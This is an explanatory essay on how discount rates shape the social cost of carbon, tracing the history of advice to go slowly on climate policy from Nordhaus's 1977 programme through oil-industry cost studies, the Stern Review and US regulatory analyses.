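Weitzman's argument for low rates in the distant future uses the same mathematics, but he averaged over possible returns on capital, while this calculation averages over people who disagree. The median cost is about $7 per ton of carbon, and 77% of respondents have a figure below the average of $30.50. If people voted on a carbon price and each preferred the option closest to their own figure, $7 would beat $30.50. A government that adopts the average gives extra influence to a patient minority. It might defend that choice on ethical grounds, but not as majority opinion.

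Under other assumptions about damage, growth and preferences, the average cost ranges from 2.7 to 195 times the cost at average preferences.

The average δ is a little over 3%, and with η above 2 and growth of 1.7% the Ramsey equation gives a discount rate of about 7%. On these figures the public is more impatient than Nordhaus, but δ depends on how the survey answers were scaled. Respondents weren't asked for a percentage, and their answers formed an index with no natural unit. Dong and colleagues scaled it so that the spread of national averages matched the spread of the economists' answers in Drupp's survey. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing the effect of disagreement than for measuring how patient people are. The questions also concerned people's own gains over one year, not what governments owe to later generations.

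Countries where these preferences imply a higher cost of carbon tend to charge more for emissions, as one would expect if voters' own impatience held policy back regardless of what economists advised. But the correlation is loose, and the share of people willing to give 1% of their income to climate action is no higher in these countries and, if anything, slightly lower.

### Safe and risky returns

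Market data give several discount rates, depending on the asset.

| Asset | Yearly return after inflation |
|---|---|
| Short-term government bills, world average, 1900–2016 | 0.8% |
| Government bonds, world average, 1900–2016 | 1.8% |
| Ten-year American government bonds, 2010–2020 | about 0% |
| Ten-year American government bonds, December 2026 | 2.95% |
| Private capital, after tax | about 5% |
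| Private capital, before tax | about 7% |

The long-run bill and bond returns come from Drupp and colleagues. *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon* (Newell, Pizer and Prest, 2022) gives the returns on capital and the bond yields for the 2010s. Nordhaus's 5.5% lies between the two figures for capital, so it did reflect market returns, though not those on safe assets. The pre-tax return on capital also held steady while interest rates fell, so an economist who regarded emissions cuts as an ordinary risky investment had no reason to lower the rate.

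Safe rates fell for about four decades after the early 1980s. By the 2010s, ten-year American bonds often paid less than inflation, and many economists concluded that a safe rate of 3% had become too high. Yields have since risen. After inflation, these bonds yielded 2.63% on 6 November 2026 and 2.92% ten days later (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*), and 2.95% by early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared ordinary and inflation-protected bonds and found that most of the rise in yields between February and September came from the real rate, not from higher expected inflation.

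Estimates of the social cost of carbon that use market rates rose as interest rates fell, and Zito Guerriero and colleagues expect the estimates to come back down. If Barrage and Nordhaus replaced their 2% safe return with 2.95% and kept the same risk premium, their near-term discount rate would rise from 4.5% to 5.45%, almost exactly the rate Nordhaus used in 2007. But the yield on a ten-year bond is a poor guide to rates over the next century. A government that tied its discount rate to this yield would have to revise its valuation of damage in 2150 whenever bond traders' expectations for the next decade changed.

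### Hundred-year leases

Few assets provide returns beyond 30 years, but property does. The economists Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel compared the prices of 100-year leases on homes with those of similar homes owned permanently. The difference is what buyers will pay today for the use of a home more than 100 years from now.

For example, if a 100-year lease costs 10% less than permanent ownership and rents stay constant, buyers are discounting at about 2.3% a year. At Nordhaus's 5.5%, the years after the first century would make up only 0.5% of the home's value, so the two prices would be almost the same. If rents grow, the same price gap implies a somewhat higher rate. Newell and colleagues report that the study found discount rates below 2.6% for payments a century away. Property is a risky asset, so the safe rate over that period may be lower still.

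This is the most direct market evidence about the distant future, and the rate it implies is much closer to the specialists' 2% than to Nordhaus's rates. It does not prove that buyers care about people in the next century, because an owner can sell long before then. Like other market evidence, it also omits the preferences of people not yet born.

### Fitting the Ramsey equation to interest rates

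A market return gives r but not the δ and η behind it, since many pairs of values produce the same r. Newell and colleagues choose between such pairs by using the way the effective discount rate falls over time when future rates are uncertain:

1. They pick a near-term rate, such as 2% or 3%.
2. A statistical model of interest rates since 1900 simulates many future paths from that starting point. Averaging the discount factors across the paths gives an effective rate for each year until 2300.
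3. They take 2,000 projections of economic growth over the same period. For a trial δ and η, the Ramsey equation turns each growth path into a path of discount rates, and averaging again gives a second set of effective rates.
4. They adjust δ and η until the second set matches the first as closely as possible, while keeping the near-term rate fixed and δ at zero or above.

The method works because raising δ lifts the effective rate by the same amount in every year, while raising η magnifies the uncertainty about growth and so makes the effective rate fall faster over time.

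| Near-term rate | δ | η |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0% | 0.99 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.25 |
| 3% | 0.8% | 1.53 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 1.86 |

At a near-term rate of 2%, the market data give Stern's δ of 0.1% without any appeal to ethics. At 5%, they give a δ higher than Nordhaus's 1.5%. The choice between safe and risky returns therefore largely determines which side the calibration seems to support. The result also depends on the statistical model, since five other models of interest rates give values of δ from zero to 1.2% at the same 2% near-term rate.

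A rule of this kind improves on a fixed discount rate because it gives damage more weight in futures where people are poorer. If incomes grow at 1% a year, people in 2200 might earn about $150,000 each, and at 3% they might earn $5 million. A fixed rate gives a dollar of damage the same present value in both cases, but with an η of 1.25 the dollar counts about 80 times as much in the poorer future. The calibration also casts doubt on the η of 2 that Nordhaus used in 2007. With a near-term rate of 3%, an η of 2 would make the effective discount rate negative after 2260, a much steeper fall than the interest-rate data suggest.

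The fitted δ does not measure how much anyone cares about future generations. Newell and colleagues did not estimate δ and η from past growth and interest rates, because economists have found little evidence that the data can identify such a relationship. Instead, they assumed that the Ramsey equation holds and found the values that fit it best. Nordhaus's method has the same limitation. An economist can use market returns to find which combinations of δ and η are consistent with the formula, but not to determine whether people save for the reasons it describes.

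## Historical documents: how advice to start slowly reached governments

Nordhaus recommended a slow start on carbon dioxide 15 years before he published DICE. Similar advice reached Washington in a National Academy of Sciences report in 1983, and from 1991 the oil industry paid for studies by consultants who opposed emissions cuts as too expensive. Discounting played a smaller part in this advice than the later dispute with Stern suggests. The Academy's committee argued mainly from scientific uncertainty and the lack of good alternatives to fossil fuels. The industry's consultants left out nearly all the benefits of climate policy, so no discount rate would have changed their conclusion.

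### Nordhaus's programme of 1977

In 1977 Nordhaus worked out an efficient programme for controlling carbon dioxide that "requires little change in the energy allocation for 20 to 40 years". Its carbon price starts low and becomes very high by the end of the twenty-first century. Aldy and Stavins credit him as the first to suggest that societies should invest in ordinary capital now and use the extra wealth to deal with the climate later. He still recommended this order in 2006, when he described the climate-policy ramp.

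Nordhaus had set out an early version of the approach in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975). He could not yet compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage they would do, because scientists knew too little about how a warmer climate would affect people. He chose limits on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which he called "arbitrary standards", and looked for the cheapest way to stay within them. He ruled out doing nothing, and he warned that no market or political mechanism would ensure the right policy.

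In a problem of this kind, the discount rate applies only to the cost of the cuts, not to climate damage. Cuts that cost $100 in 30 years have a present cost of $20 at a rate of 5.5% and $66 at 1.4%. A high rate therefore makes postponing the cuts more attractive, but the limit determines how much carbon dioxide eventually accumulates. Nordhaus would have had some reason to wait even at a low rate, because emissions would take decades to reach the limit and new technology might make the cuts cheaper.

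A few years after giving his 1977 advice, Nordhaus wrote in *Thinking About Carbon Dioxide* that nobody had yet tried to weigh the costs of controlling carbon dioxide against the benefits. His advice therefore cannot have been based on the present value of damage in the distant future, which he and Stern later argued about.

That year Nordhaus also joined President Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, where he stayed until 1979. Although he was well placed to put his own advice into practice, Aldy and Stavins note that he served before the American government took a serious interest in climate change. He worked there on energy, agriculture, welfare and regulation.

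Carter's energy policy called for large changes. To make the country less dependent on imported oil after the embargo of the 1970s, he proposed in 1979 to spend $88 billion on synthetic fuels from coal and oil shale, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) cites a 1980 article in which the deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that the administration planned to triple coal use by 1995. Her article discussed acid rain and water quality but did not mention carbon dioxide.

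Some officials did know about the problem. In April 1980 Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, objected that a draft report by another White House office exaggerated it. He argued that the country was already in trouble over energy, inflation and foreign affairs, and that the hazards of carbon dioxide were still "speculative and uncertain". These are reasons to give climate change a low priority, but they don't concern how much future welfare should count.

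### Scientists who also advised waiting

Scientists as well as economists advised governments to wait. In 1979 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, mostly on defence, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2–3 °C and the poles by 10 °C. The group still concluded that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions", because the uncertainties were too great. A World Meteorological Organization meeting in Villach, Austria, also considered it premature to plan for controlling carbon dioxide.

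In 1980 the economist Thomas Schelling chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on the economic and social aspects of climate change, which Nordhaus joined after leaving government. The panel wrote to the Academy that "we can learn faster than the problem can develop". This is the version of the option-value argument that favours delay, and someone who gave future generations full weight could accept it. Weitzman later warned that the evidence could come too late, in which case the argument fails.

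### The 1983 Academy report

The Energy Security Act of 1980, which set up Carter's synthetic fuels programme, also ordered the National Academy to study what burning fossil fuels would do to the climate and the economy. The Academy gave the job to a committee under William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Its report, *Changing Climate*, appeared in October 1983 and was nearly 500 pages long. Individual specialists wrote most of the chapters, and a 90-page synthesis presented the views of the whole committee.

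Nordhaus and his colleague Gary Yohe forecast emissions by assigning low, middle and high values to uncertain quantities, such as population growth, economic growth and the ease of replacing fossil fuels, and running their model with many combinations. On average, carbon dioxide reached about 600 parts per million, roughly double its natural level, around 2070. Earlier forecasters had often extended past growth in fossil fuel use into the future. Extending the past rate of 4.3% a year would have put the doubling at about 2035. The 35-year difference came from the emissions forecast, before anyone applied a discount rate.

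Both economists were doubtful about cutting emissions. Nordhaus wrote that a tax on fossil fuels would reduce them, but that deliberately modifying the climate or adapting to a warmer world was "likely to be more economical". Schelling argued that even if fossil fuels caused the problem, burning less of them was not necessarily the solution, and he expected migration and adaptation to work better. Franta (2021), in *Weaponizing economics*, objects that neither supported his view with a detailed analysis, and that nobody could know whether adaptation was cheaper without estimating the damage. The lack of an estimate also makes it hard to blame a discount rate, since there was no damage figure for a high rate to reduce.

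The other chapters also made the problem look less urgent. Roger Revelle, an oceanographer who had worked on carbon dioxide for decades, expected the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres in a century, compared with 144 to 217 centimetres in earlier studies. He warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might eventually collapse and flood many of the world's large cities, but experts at a workshop he led thought this very unlikely to happen within 200 years. Revelle told them that people could no doubt adapt if the collapse took several centuries. He was talking about how long people would have to prepare, though a critic might see this as a way of discounting the distant future.

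The committee said it was "deeply concerned" about the expected changes, and Nierenberg called for "concern, but not panic". The committee did not propose moving away from fossil fuels. It recommended more research, including on alternative fuels, and suggested that other greenhouse gases might be easier to control first.

Two days before the Academy's *Changing Climate* came out, the EPA published a more alarming report that predicted over 5 °C of warming by 2100 but reached much the same policy conclusion. EPA staff estimated that even a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would lower the warming only to 3.5 °C, and they considered such a ban economically and politically impossible. The Reagan administration cited *Changing Climate* as evidence that the EPA had exaggerated. According to Franta, the administration also used it to promote coal.

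### Two readings of the committee's summary

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that Nierenberg had used the synthesis to play down his scientific colleagues' concerns. They thought that scientists were moving towards a consensus for action by 1980, and that the synthesis went against it because Nierenberg, a political conservative, sided with the two economists, who thought people would adapt. Franta shares this view of the synthesis and adds that Nierenberg co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute the year after it appeared. The institute then opposed climate policy for decades.

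Nierenberg and colleagues reply that the whole committee agreed with the synthesis. The lead author, Nicolas Nierenberg, is the son of the committee's chairman, William Nierenberg, but the argument rests mostly on minutes, letters and peer reviews that other historians can check. These records show that Congress had asked for an assessment of the economic effects, which is why the committee included economists. The Academy's climate board had picked William Nierenberg to lead its carbon dioxide work in 1979, a year before Reagan's election. A staff member, Jesse Ausubel, wrote the synthesis, and most of the outside reviewers thought it well balanced. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, recalled in 2007 that no member had raised an explicit objection and that he would have stopped the report if one had.

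The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who reviewed the draft, complained that its tone left the impression of "let's cool it" and wanted the committee to recommend nuclear power. Another reviewer had the opposite complaint, that the committee had missed a chance to calm exaggerated fears.

The rebuttal is convincing on the narrow question of whether the committee agreed. Four years earlier, JASON had also advised waiting, and the scientific chapters of *Changing Climate* contained much reassuring material. The minutes are weaker evidence of how strongly each member felt. A scientist who disliked the tone might have let it pass, particularly because the synthesis also called for a large research programme. Nierenberg's later career suggests what he thought of climate policy but doesn't prove that he distorted the 1983 report.

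Neither account gives discounting a central role. Oreskes and her colleagues blame the chairman's politics and the economists' faith in adaptation, while their critics point to uncertainty and the lack of practical alternatives. Schelling's assumption that the changes lay beyond the lifetimes of the people then making decisions is the closest either account comes to discounting, but he also used the long delay to argue that nobody could know what problems the world would have by then.

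### The first Bush administration

Climate change became a major political issue in 1988, when the climate scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming was probably already under way and a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. President George H. W. Bush, who took office the next year, did not adopt that target. In 1991 his Department of Energy estimated that meeting it would require a carbon tax of $500 per ton. The department promoted an energy strategy under which American emissions would keep growing until at least 2015.

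Nordhaus published his first full appraisal of emissions cuts, "To Slow or Not to Slow", in the same year. According to Dietz and Stern's *Endogenous Growth, Convexity of Damage and Climate Risk*, many readers concluded from this article and the later DICE models that efficient controls should be modest and rise slowly. The article appeared early enough to influence Bush's later decisions, but DICE did not. *An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases* (Nordhaus, 1992) introduced the model to a wide scientific audience in November 1992, five months after governments signed a climate convention in Rio de Janeiro and in the month Bush lost the presidential election.

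Timing is not the only problem for the discounting explanation. Nordhaus found that a modest carbon tax would be efficient and that rigid limits on emissions would be costly. Bush opposed binding limits but never introduced the tax. His policy fell far short of the Toronto target, and a high discount rate might help justify some of that shortfall, but the policy was also weaker than what Nordhaus advised.

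Bush's officials could also have consulted William Cline, whose 1992 book called for strong action. If they had based policy on economic advice, they would have had to choose between Cline and Nordhaus, but the administration had already taken its position.

### Studies paid for by the oil industry

The American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the American oil industry, hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates to produce its own estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. In 1991 the firm's economist David Montgomery estimated that a 20% cut would require a tax of $200 per ton of carbon, or about $55 per ton of carbon dioxide, and would lower American output by 1.7% in 2020 and 2.4% in 2100.

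Montgomery also claimed that preventing warming would bring no economic benefit until 2100, and that the damage would never exceed 0.5% of output. Franta finds little evidence for either claim. On Montgomery's figures, the policy costs more than it saves in both 2020 and 2100, and the damage never becomes large enough to reverse this, so the policy would fail a cost-benefit test even at a discount rate of zero. The assumption that damage would stay tiny was enough to produce a result that critics usually attribute to a high discount rate.

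The industry's later studies left out the benefits altogether. In 1993 President Clinton proposed the BTU tax, a tax on the energy content of fuels, and the institute again paid Montgomery for an estimate. He concluded that the tax would eliminate nearly 400,000 jobs and lower output by $73 billion by 1998. The discount rate has little effect on a loss only five years away. The present value of the lost output is $68 billion at Stern's 1.4% and $56 billion at Nordhaus's 5.5%, so the higher rate makes the tax look slightly cheaper. Because the estimate counted only costs, no discount rate could make it show a net benefit.

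A lobbying group that the institute set up with other industries spent millions of dollars campaigning against the tax, targeting Democratic senators in closely divided states. The industry defeated the tax in the Senate by warning voters about jobs and prices in the next few years. The tax was closer to the moderate energy pricing that Nordhaus favoured than to Stern's immediate deep cuts.

### The campaign against Kyoto

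Charles River Associates produced several more studies as governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries. Franta reconstructs how the firm estimated the cost in that year:

1. The economists projected that emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030 without a climate policy.
2. They compared this with paths that held emissions at or 10% below their 1990 level from 2010 onwards.
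3. They assumed that countries would close the gap mainly by using less energy, and calculated how far energy prices would have to rise.
4. They converted the higher prices into losses of output, jobs and trade.

The carbon price was $200–350 per ton of carbon in 2010 and $430–580 in 2030, or roughly $55–95 and $117–158 per ton of carbon dioxide. The model allowed for clean energy once the price was high enough, but assumed it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much in a more optimistic case. The economists also assumed that the economy was already working as well as it could, so any limit on emissions would reduce growth.

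These figures reached Congress quickly. Montgomery testified before committees of both houses, and Senator Chuck Hagel quoted estimates from Montgomery's firm to support a resolution against the proposed treaty. The Senate passed the resolution 95 to 0 in July 1997. The cost estimates were only one of the reasons senators gave, as the resolution also objected that the treaty would not bind developing countries. Mobil publicized the study in advertisements in The New York Times without mentioning that the industry had paid for it.

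One of the firm's arguments resembled Nordhaus's advice from 1977. In a study for American carmakers, its economists wrote that countries did not need to reduce emissions below their normal path until well after 2010. A high discount rate can support such advice. But the economists also claimed that emissions could keep rising until 2020 even if governments decided to hold carbon dioxide at about 350 parts per million. Franta points out that this makes little sense, since the extra emissions would raise the concentration.

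The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and in 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew his support, citing the cost to the economy. His administration later announced a voluntary programme meant to slow the growth of emissions, much as the oil industry had suggested. According to Franta, the administration had privately told the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group opposed to climate policy, that it had listened to the group's requests. In his 2006 response to Stern, Nordhaus remarked that Bush had rejected the protocol without any discernible economic analysis.

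Nordhaus, the leading gradualist, had also criticized the Kyoto treaty, but he and President Bush disagreed about what should replace it. Nordhaus wanted a carbon price, and Bush did not adopt one.

Politicians kept using the consultants' figures after Kyoto. Senator James Inhofe cited Charles River Associates against bills to cap and trade emissions in 2004, 2005 and 2008. The Senate rejected the first of these bills by 55 votes to 43 in 2003 and a second version by 60 to 38 in 2005. Montgomery and his former colleague Paul Bernstein were working for another firm by 2017, when President Trump justified leaving the Paris Agreement with a study they had written there with others. It estimated that the agreement would eliminate 6.5 million jobs by 2040.

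Franta concludes that the consultants played a key role in weakening and delaying American climate policy. He has worked as an expert in climate litigation, but his account rests on public speeches, testimony and reports, which show clearly who paid for the studies and who used them. It is harder to say how many votes the studies changed. Inhofe opposed emissions limits year after year and would probably have voted the same way with different numbers. The high estimates also came from more than one firm. Inhofe said Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers had put the yearly cost of cap and trade in the same range of $300–400 billion, though the oil industry helped fund that group too.

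### Analysis as a light bulb or a rock

Aldy and Stavins, borrowing an image from a Harvard colleague, write that economic analysis can be a light bulb that helps officials see whether a policy is worth adopting, or a rock that people who have already made up their minds throw at their opponents. They add that expert testimony to Congress is increasingly used as a rock. Hagel and Inhofe used the industry's studies this way.

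Their main subject is Nordhaus's own influence, which they trace along three routes.

The first is personal service. Besides serving two years under Carter, he led National Academy panels on environmental accounting in the 1990s and on the tax code from 2011 to 2013. The second panel found that some tax breaks for clean energy were an expensive way to cut emissions and that some for fossil fuels might increase them. The government did not adopt either panel's recommendations. His most lasting contribution may have come under Carter, when he and his colleagues pressed regulators to compare the costs and benefits of new rules. Reagan formally required such comparisons in 1981.

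The second route is research that officials use directly in making policy. Aldy and Stavins find only one clear case in Nordhaus's career: the Obama administration used DICE as one of three models for estimating the social cost of carbon. They think this kind of influence is rare for any environmental economist. This came more than 30 years after the 1977 programme and gave regulators a reason to count climate damage at all, so it can hardly explain why governments did so little in the 1980s and 1990s.

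Aldy and Stavins consider the third route, indirect influence, the most common and the hardest to trace. Nordhaus helped spread the ideas of a carbon tax, an efficient path for emissions and a balance between growth and climate protection. By 2020, governments had introduced or scheduled 51 carbon taxes and emissions trading systems. But governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement despite his criticism of both. Negotiators gave no serious attention to his proposed alternative, a club of countries that share a carbon price and put tariffs on imports from nonmembers. Aldy and Stavins observe that simple symbols, such as a 2 °C limit or net zero emissions, sometimes matter more than the best research.

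This fits poorly with the discounting explanation, which assumes that governments followed the gradualists' advice. They repeatedly adopted temperature and emissions targets that Nordhaus opposed, then did too little to meet them. But advice can influence policy without leaving much evidence. Charles Schultze, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers when Nordhaus served on it, thought economists sometimes achieve most by stopping bad ideas. An adviser might talk a minister out of an ambitious carbon tax in a conversation that nobody writes down.

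Documents are better evidence of what people knew and whom they paid than of why they acted. The best direct testimony about motive comes from Bernstein, who told Franta in 2017 that the oil industry had probably known his firm's models would show a cost. He regretted that the studies did not tell "the whole story". This is one man's memory, two decades later, of what he thought his clients wanted. A senator's speech gives only the reason the senator chose to offer in public. Private papers showing that a president asked about the discount rate before rejecting a carbon tax would be strong evidence for the discounting explanation. The absence of such papers counts against it, but less strongly, because people seldom record every reason for a decision.

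### The Stern Review and Britain's climate law

Britain is the best place to look for a case where a low discount rate changed policy, because its government asked for economic advice and then passed a strong climate law. Gordon Brown, who ran the Treasury, commissioned Stern's review in July 2005. When it appeared in October 2006, Prime Minister Tony Blair called it the most important report on the future that his government had published. Two weeks later the government announced a climate change bill. Parliament passed it in November 2008 with almost no opposition, making Britain the first country with a legally binding long-term target for cutting emissions.

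The review's headline comparison, a loss of at least 5% of world output against a cost of about 1%, was simple enough for politicians to repeat. Stern's low values for δ and η had a large effect on the 5% figure, but much of the press coverage gave the impression that the case rested on new climate science. Economists noticed the effect of these values at once. Nordhaus called the review primarily a political document and complained that the government had published it without an independent review of its methods.

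He was right that a government with a policy to promote had paid for the work, just as the oil industry had paid for Montgomery's. But Stern counted both the costs and the benefits of cutting emissions, so other economists could replace his discount rate and see what changed, which they could not do with a study that left out the benefits. The Treasury also needed Stern's ethical assumptions less than his critics implied, because Rose's rough calculation using the Treasury's own higher discount rates still put the benefits slightly above the costs.

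The dates suggest that the review helped the law pass but did not start the push for it. The environmental group Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a climate law in May 2005, before Brown commissioned the review. More than 400 members of Parliament backed the idea, and the opposition Conservatives called for a bill the month before the review came out. With the two main parties competing for green voters, the government had good reasons to act whatever Stern concluded. His support probably made it harder for the Treasury or business groups to object that the bill would ruin the economy.

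The British government's first draft of the Climate Change Bill required a 60% cut in carbon dioxide by 2050, a goal that a royal commission had recommended in 2000 and ministers had accepted in 2003. Parliament raised it to 80% on the advice of a new Committee on Climate Change. The committee first considered how much warming the world should risk, then worked out Britain's share of the necessary emissions cuts, without weighing the discounted damage from warming against the cost of the cuts.

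## Regulatory records: whether the discount rate changed decisions

For most of the period from 2008 to 2025, American agencies that wanted to limit emissions had to weigh the cost of a rule against the discounted value of the damage it would prevent, a comparison that Britain's climate committee left out. The published analyses show that a different discount rate would seldom have changed the result, because savings on fuel and gains in health usually covered the cost even without counting the benefits of lower carbon emissions. The rate had more influence on which version of a rule looked best.

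### From a court ruling to $21 per ton

Under President Clinton's 1993 executive order, an agency may adopt a major rule only if it concludes that the benefits justify the costs. Until 2008, agencies left climate damage out of this calculation. For example, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards for light trucks built from 2008 to 2011, it added fuel-saving technology to each manufacturer's planned fleet until the next improvement would cost as much as it was worth. It gave the avoided carbon dioxide no value, arguing that published estimates of its value varied too widely.

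In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reasoning. The judges accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero", and noted that the agency had priced other uncertain effects, such as noise and congestion. They also thought the omission could have affected the standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had calculated that a value of $50 per ton of carbon ($13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide) would raise the 2011 standard by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, while the entire rule raised it by 1.5 miles per gallon over three years. The court ordered the agency to include a value.

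At first each agency chose its own value for the social cost of carbon. The Department of Transportation used $2 per ton of carbon dioxide for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published preliminary figures of $68 at a discount rate of about 2% and $40 at about 3%. In 2009 the Obama administration formed a working group to agree on common values. Its interim central figure, $19, was the midpoint between the model estimates of $33 at 3% and $5 at 5%.

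The *Technical Support Document* (2010), the full report of the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, averaged the results of three models, including DICE. It estimated the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010 at $5 with a discount rate of 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. It used $21 as the central value and added a fourth estimate, $65, for unusually severe damage at 3%.

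The 3% rate came from Circular A-4, a 2003 White House manual on cost-benefit analysis. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *EPA's Proposal to Repeal the Clean Power Plan* (2018), the manual recommends 3% for rules that mainly affect consumption, based on the return on long-term government debt over the previous 30 years. It recommends 7% for rules that displace private investment. The working group treated climate damage as lost consumption and left out the 7% rate.

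The discount rate helps determine the official value for each year's emissions, and an agency then applies it again to convert each year's benefit into a present value. If an efficiency standard prevents a million tons of emissions in 2030, the benefit discounted to 2010 is $30.5 million at 2.5%, $18.2 million at 3% and $3.7 million at 5%.

### Fifty-three analyses with and without carbon

Hahn and Ritz (2015), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, tested whether the new values changed policy. They searched federal records for major rules that mentioned the social cost of carbon and found 36 with usable figures, issued between May 2008 and April 2013. Some rules covered several products or industries, so there were 53 cost-benefit analyses. More than half covered energy standards for equipment such as dishwashers and electric motors. Most of the others covered limits on hazardous pollution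 from large sites such as refineries and power stations. For each analysis, Hahn and Ritz compared net benefits (benefits minus costs) with and without the social cost of carbon.

Including carbon did not change whether net benefits were positive or negative in any of the 53 main comparisons. Fifty policies had positive net benefits. The other three, which limited pollution from boilers and steam-powered generating plants, had negative net benefits, and the EPA apparently approved them because the law required limits. Among the 50, carbon accounted for 14% of net benefits on average and 70% at most.

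Hahn and Ritz found exceptions only when they changed the method. With other costs and benefits discounted at 7%, a standard for one class of drinks vending machine had a net cost of $3 million without carbon and a net benefit of $9 million with it. They also examined 72 smaller parts of the rules separately and found that counting carbon changed the sign of the net benefit in two, one for vending machines and one for commercial heating and air-conditioning equipment.

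Hahn and Ritz were testing something broader, but their result also provides a good deal of evidence about discounting. Leaving carbon out has the same effect as discounting climate damage so heavily that it is worth nothing. If a rule passes both with no carbon value and with the official one, it also passes at every value in between, including those that Nordhaus's rates would give. A lower discount rate would only have added to the benefits of most of these rules. A few rules increased emissions slightly, but counting the carbon reduced their net benefits by at most 2%, so they would have passed even at a carbon value several times higher.

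The carbon value had more effect on the choice between versions of a rule. Agencies often consider several levels of strictness, and Hahn and Ritz could compare the chosen version with at least one rejected alternative for 43 policies. Including the carbon value changed which version had the highest net benefits in 12 of them. In six of those 12 cases, the agency chose the version that ranked highest with carbon included.

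They then roughly estimated how many decisions this had changed. Agencies chose the top-ranked version in 58% of cases and each of the others in about 11%, so moving into first place raised a version's chance of being chosen by about 47 percentage points. Carbon changed which version ranked first in 28% of cases. Multiplying 28% by 47% gives about 13%, or roughly one decision in eight.

That figure depends on the assumption that agencies chose versions because they ranked first. Hahn and Ritz searched the rules for any statement that the carbon value had been decisive and found none. The law also requires the Department of Energy, which issued most of the rules in this comparison, to weigh seven factors, including the effects on manufacturers and competition. An agency could have preferred a strict standard for one of those reasons and found afterwards that the carbon value supported it.

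### Rules the comparison misses

Hahn and Ritz could not observe rules that no agency proposed. They doubted that the carbon value had much effect on which rules agencies considered, because laws and court decisions usually force an agency to act. That is plausible for dishwasher standards, which Congress requires. But their reasoning applies less well to the carbon taxes and limits on coal that governments never introduced, which the discounting explanation also covers.

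Agencies may also have chosen policies that reduced emissions and saved money anyway, as Hahn and Ritz suggest. All three rules in their sample that aimed mainly at climate change were vehicle standards, and estimated fuel savings covered the cost of each.

The fuel savings are open to dispute. A driver who buys a less efficient car may have considered the fuel bill and preferred a bigger or safer vehicle, in which case the official analysis overstates what the driver gains from the standard. When Hahn and Ritz set fuel savings to zero, the carbon value became decisive in one of seven vehicle analyses. It became decisive in all three vehicle climate rules if the standards stayed in place until 2050. They regarded both assumptions as extreme, but the exercise shows that the carbon value mattered little partly because the agencies counted so many other benefits.

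The data also end when the official value was still low. A much higher value, such as the $190 the EPA adopted in 2023, would probably have changed the best version of more than 12 policies, because a higher value favours versions that prevent more emissions.

### The Clean Power Plan

Carbon was the main target of the Clean Power Plan, the EPA's 2015 rule to cut emissions from existing power stations. Aldy and Stavins contrast Hahn and Ritz's result with a 2014 article by William Pizer and colleagues on the proposed version of the plan. Pizer's group showed that the choice of carbon value could determine whether the climate benefits alone exceeded the costs.

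The EPA later estimated that the final plan would prevent about 376 million metric tons of emissions in 2030 and cost $5.1 billion to $8.4 billion that year. The Congressional Research Service lists the values per ton that the EPA used in 2015, which covered worldwide damage, and the two it used in 2017, which covered damage in the United States. Multiplying each value by the tons prevented gives the climate benefit.

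| Damage counted and discount rate | Value per ton in 2030 | Climate benefit in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2.5% | $77 | $29 billion |
| Worldwide, 3% | $53 | $20 billion |
| Worldwide, 5% | $17 | $6 billion |
| United States only, 3% | $7 | about $3 billion |
| United States only, 7% | $1 | less than $1 billion |

When the EPA counted worldwide damage and used a 3% discount rate, the plan's climate benefits were more than twice the highest cost estimate. At 5% they fell within the range of cost estimates, so the discount rate alone could decide whether the plan passed on climate grounds. But once the EPA counted only American damage, the plan failed this test even at 3%, so raising the rate to 7% reduced the benefits further but did not change the result.

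The plan also had large health benefits, because power stations that burn less coal emit less sulphur dioxide and fine dust. The EPA put total benefits at $31 billion to $54 billion in 2030. Subtracting $20 billion of climate benefits from the lowest total leaves about $11 billion, which is still more than the highest cost estimate. With health fully counted, the plan's benefits exceeded its costs even with carbon emissions valued at zero, as was the case for the rules in Hahn and Ritz's sample.

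When the Trump administration proposed to repeal the plan in 2017, the EPA therefore needed more than a new carbon value to make repeal look worthwhile. In some comparisons it assumed that fine dust caused no deaths below certain concentrations, and in one it left out the health benefits. The resulting estimates of repeal's net effect in 2030 ranged from a loss of $28.3 billion to a gain of $14 billion.

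None of these figures decided what happened to the plan. The Supreme Court had suspended it in February 2016, before it took effect. The EPA based its proposed repeal on the argument that the plan exceeded the agency's powers under the Clean Air Act, which would make it unlawful whatever its benefits.

### Damage abroad and damage later

The American figure fell so far in 2017 for two reasons. Counting only domestic damage cut the 2030 value from $53 to $7 at the same 3% rate. Raising the rate to 7% then cut it from $7 to $1. Each change reduced the value by about 86%, so attributing the whole fall to discounting greatly overstates its effect.

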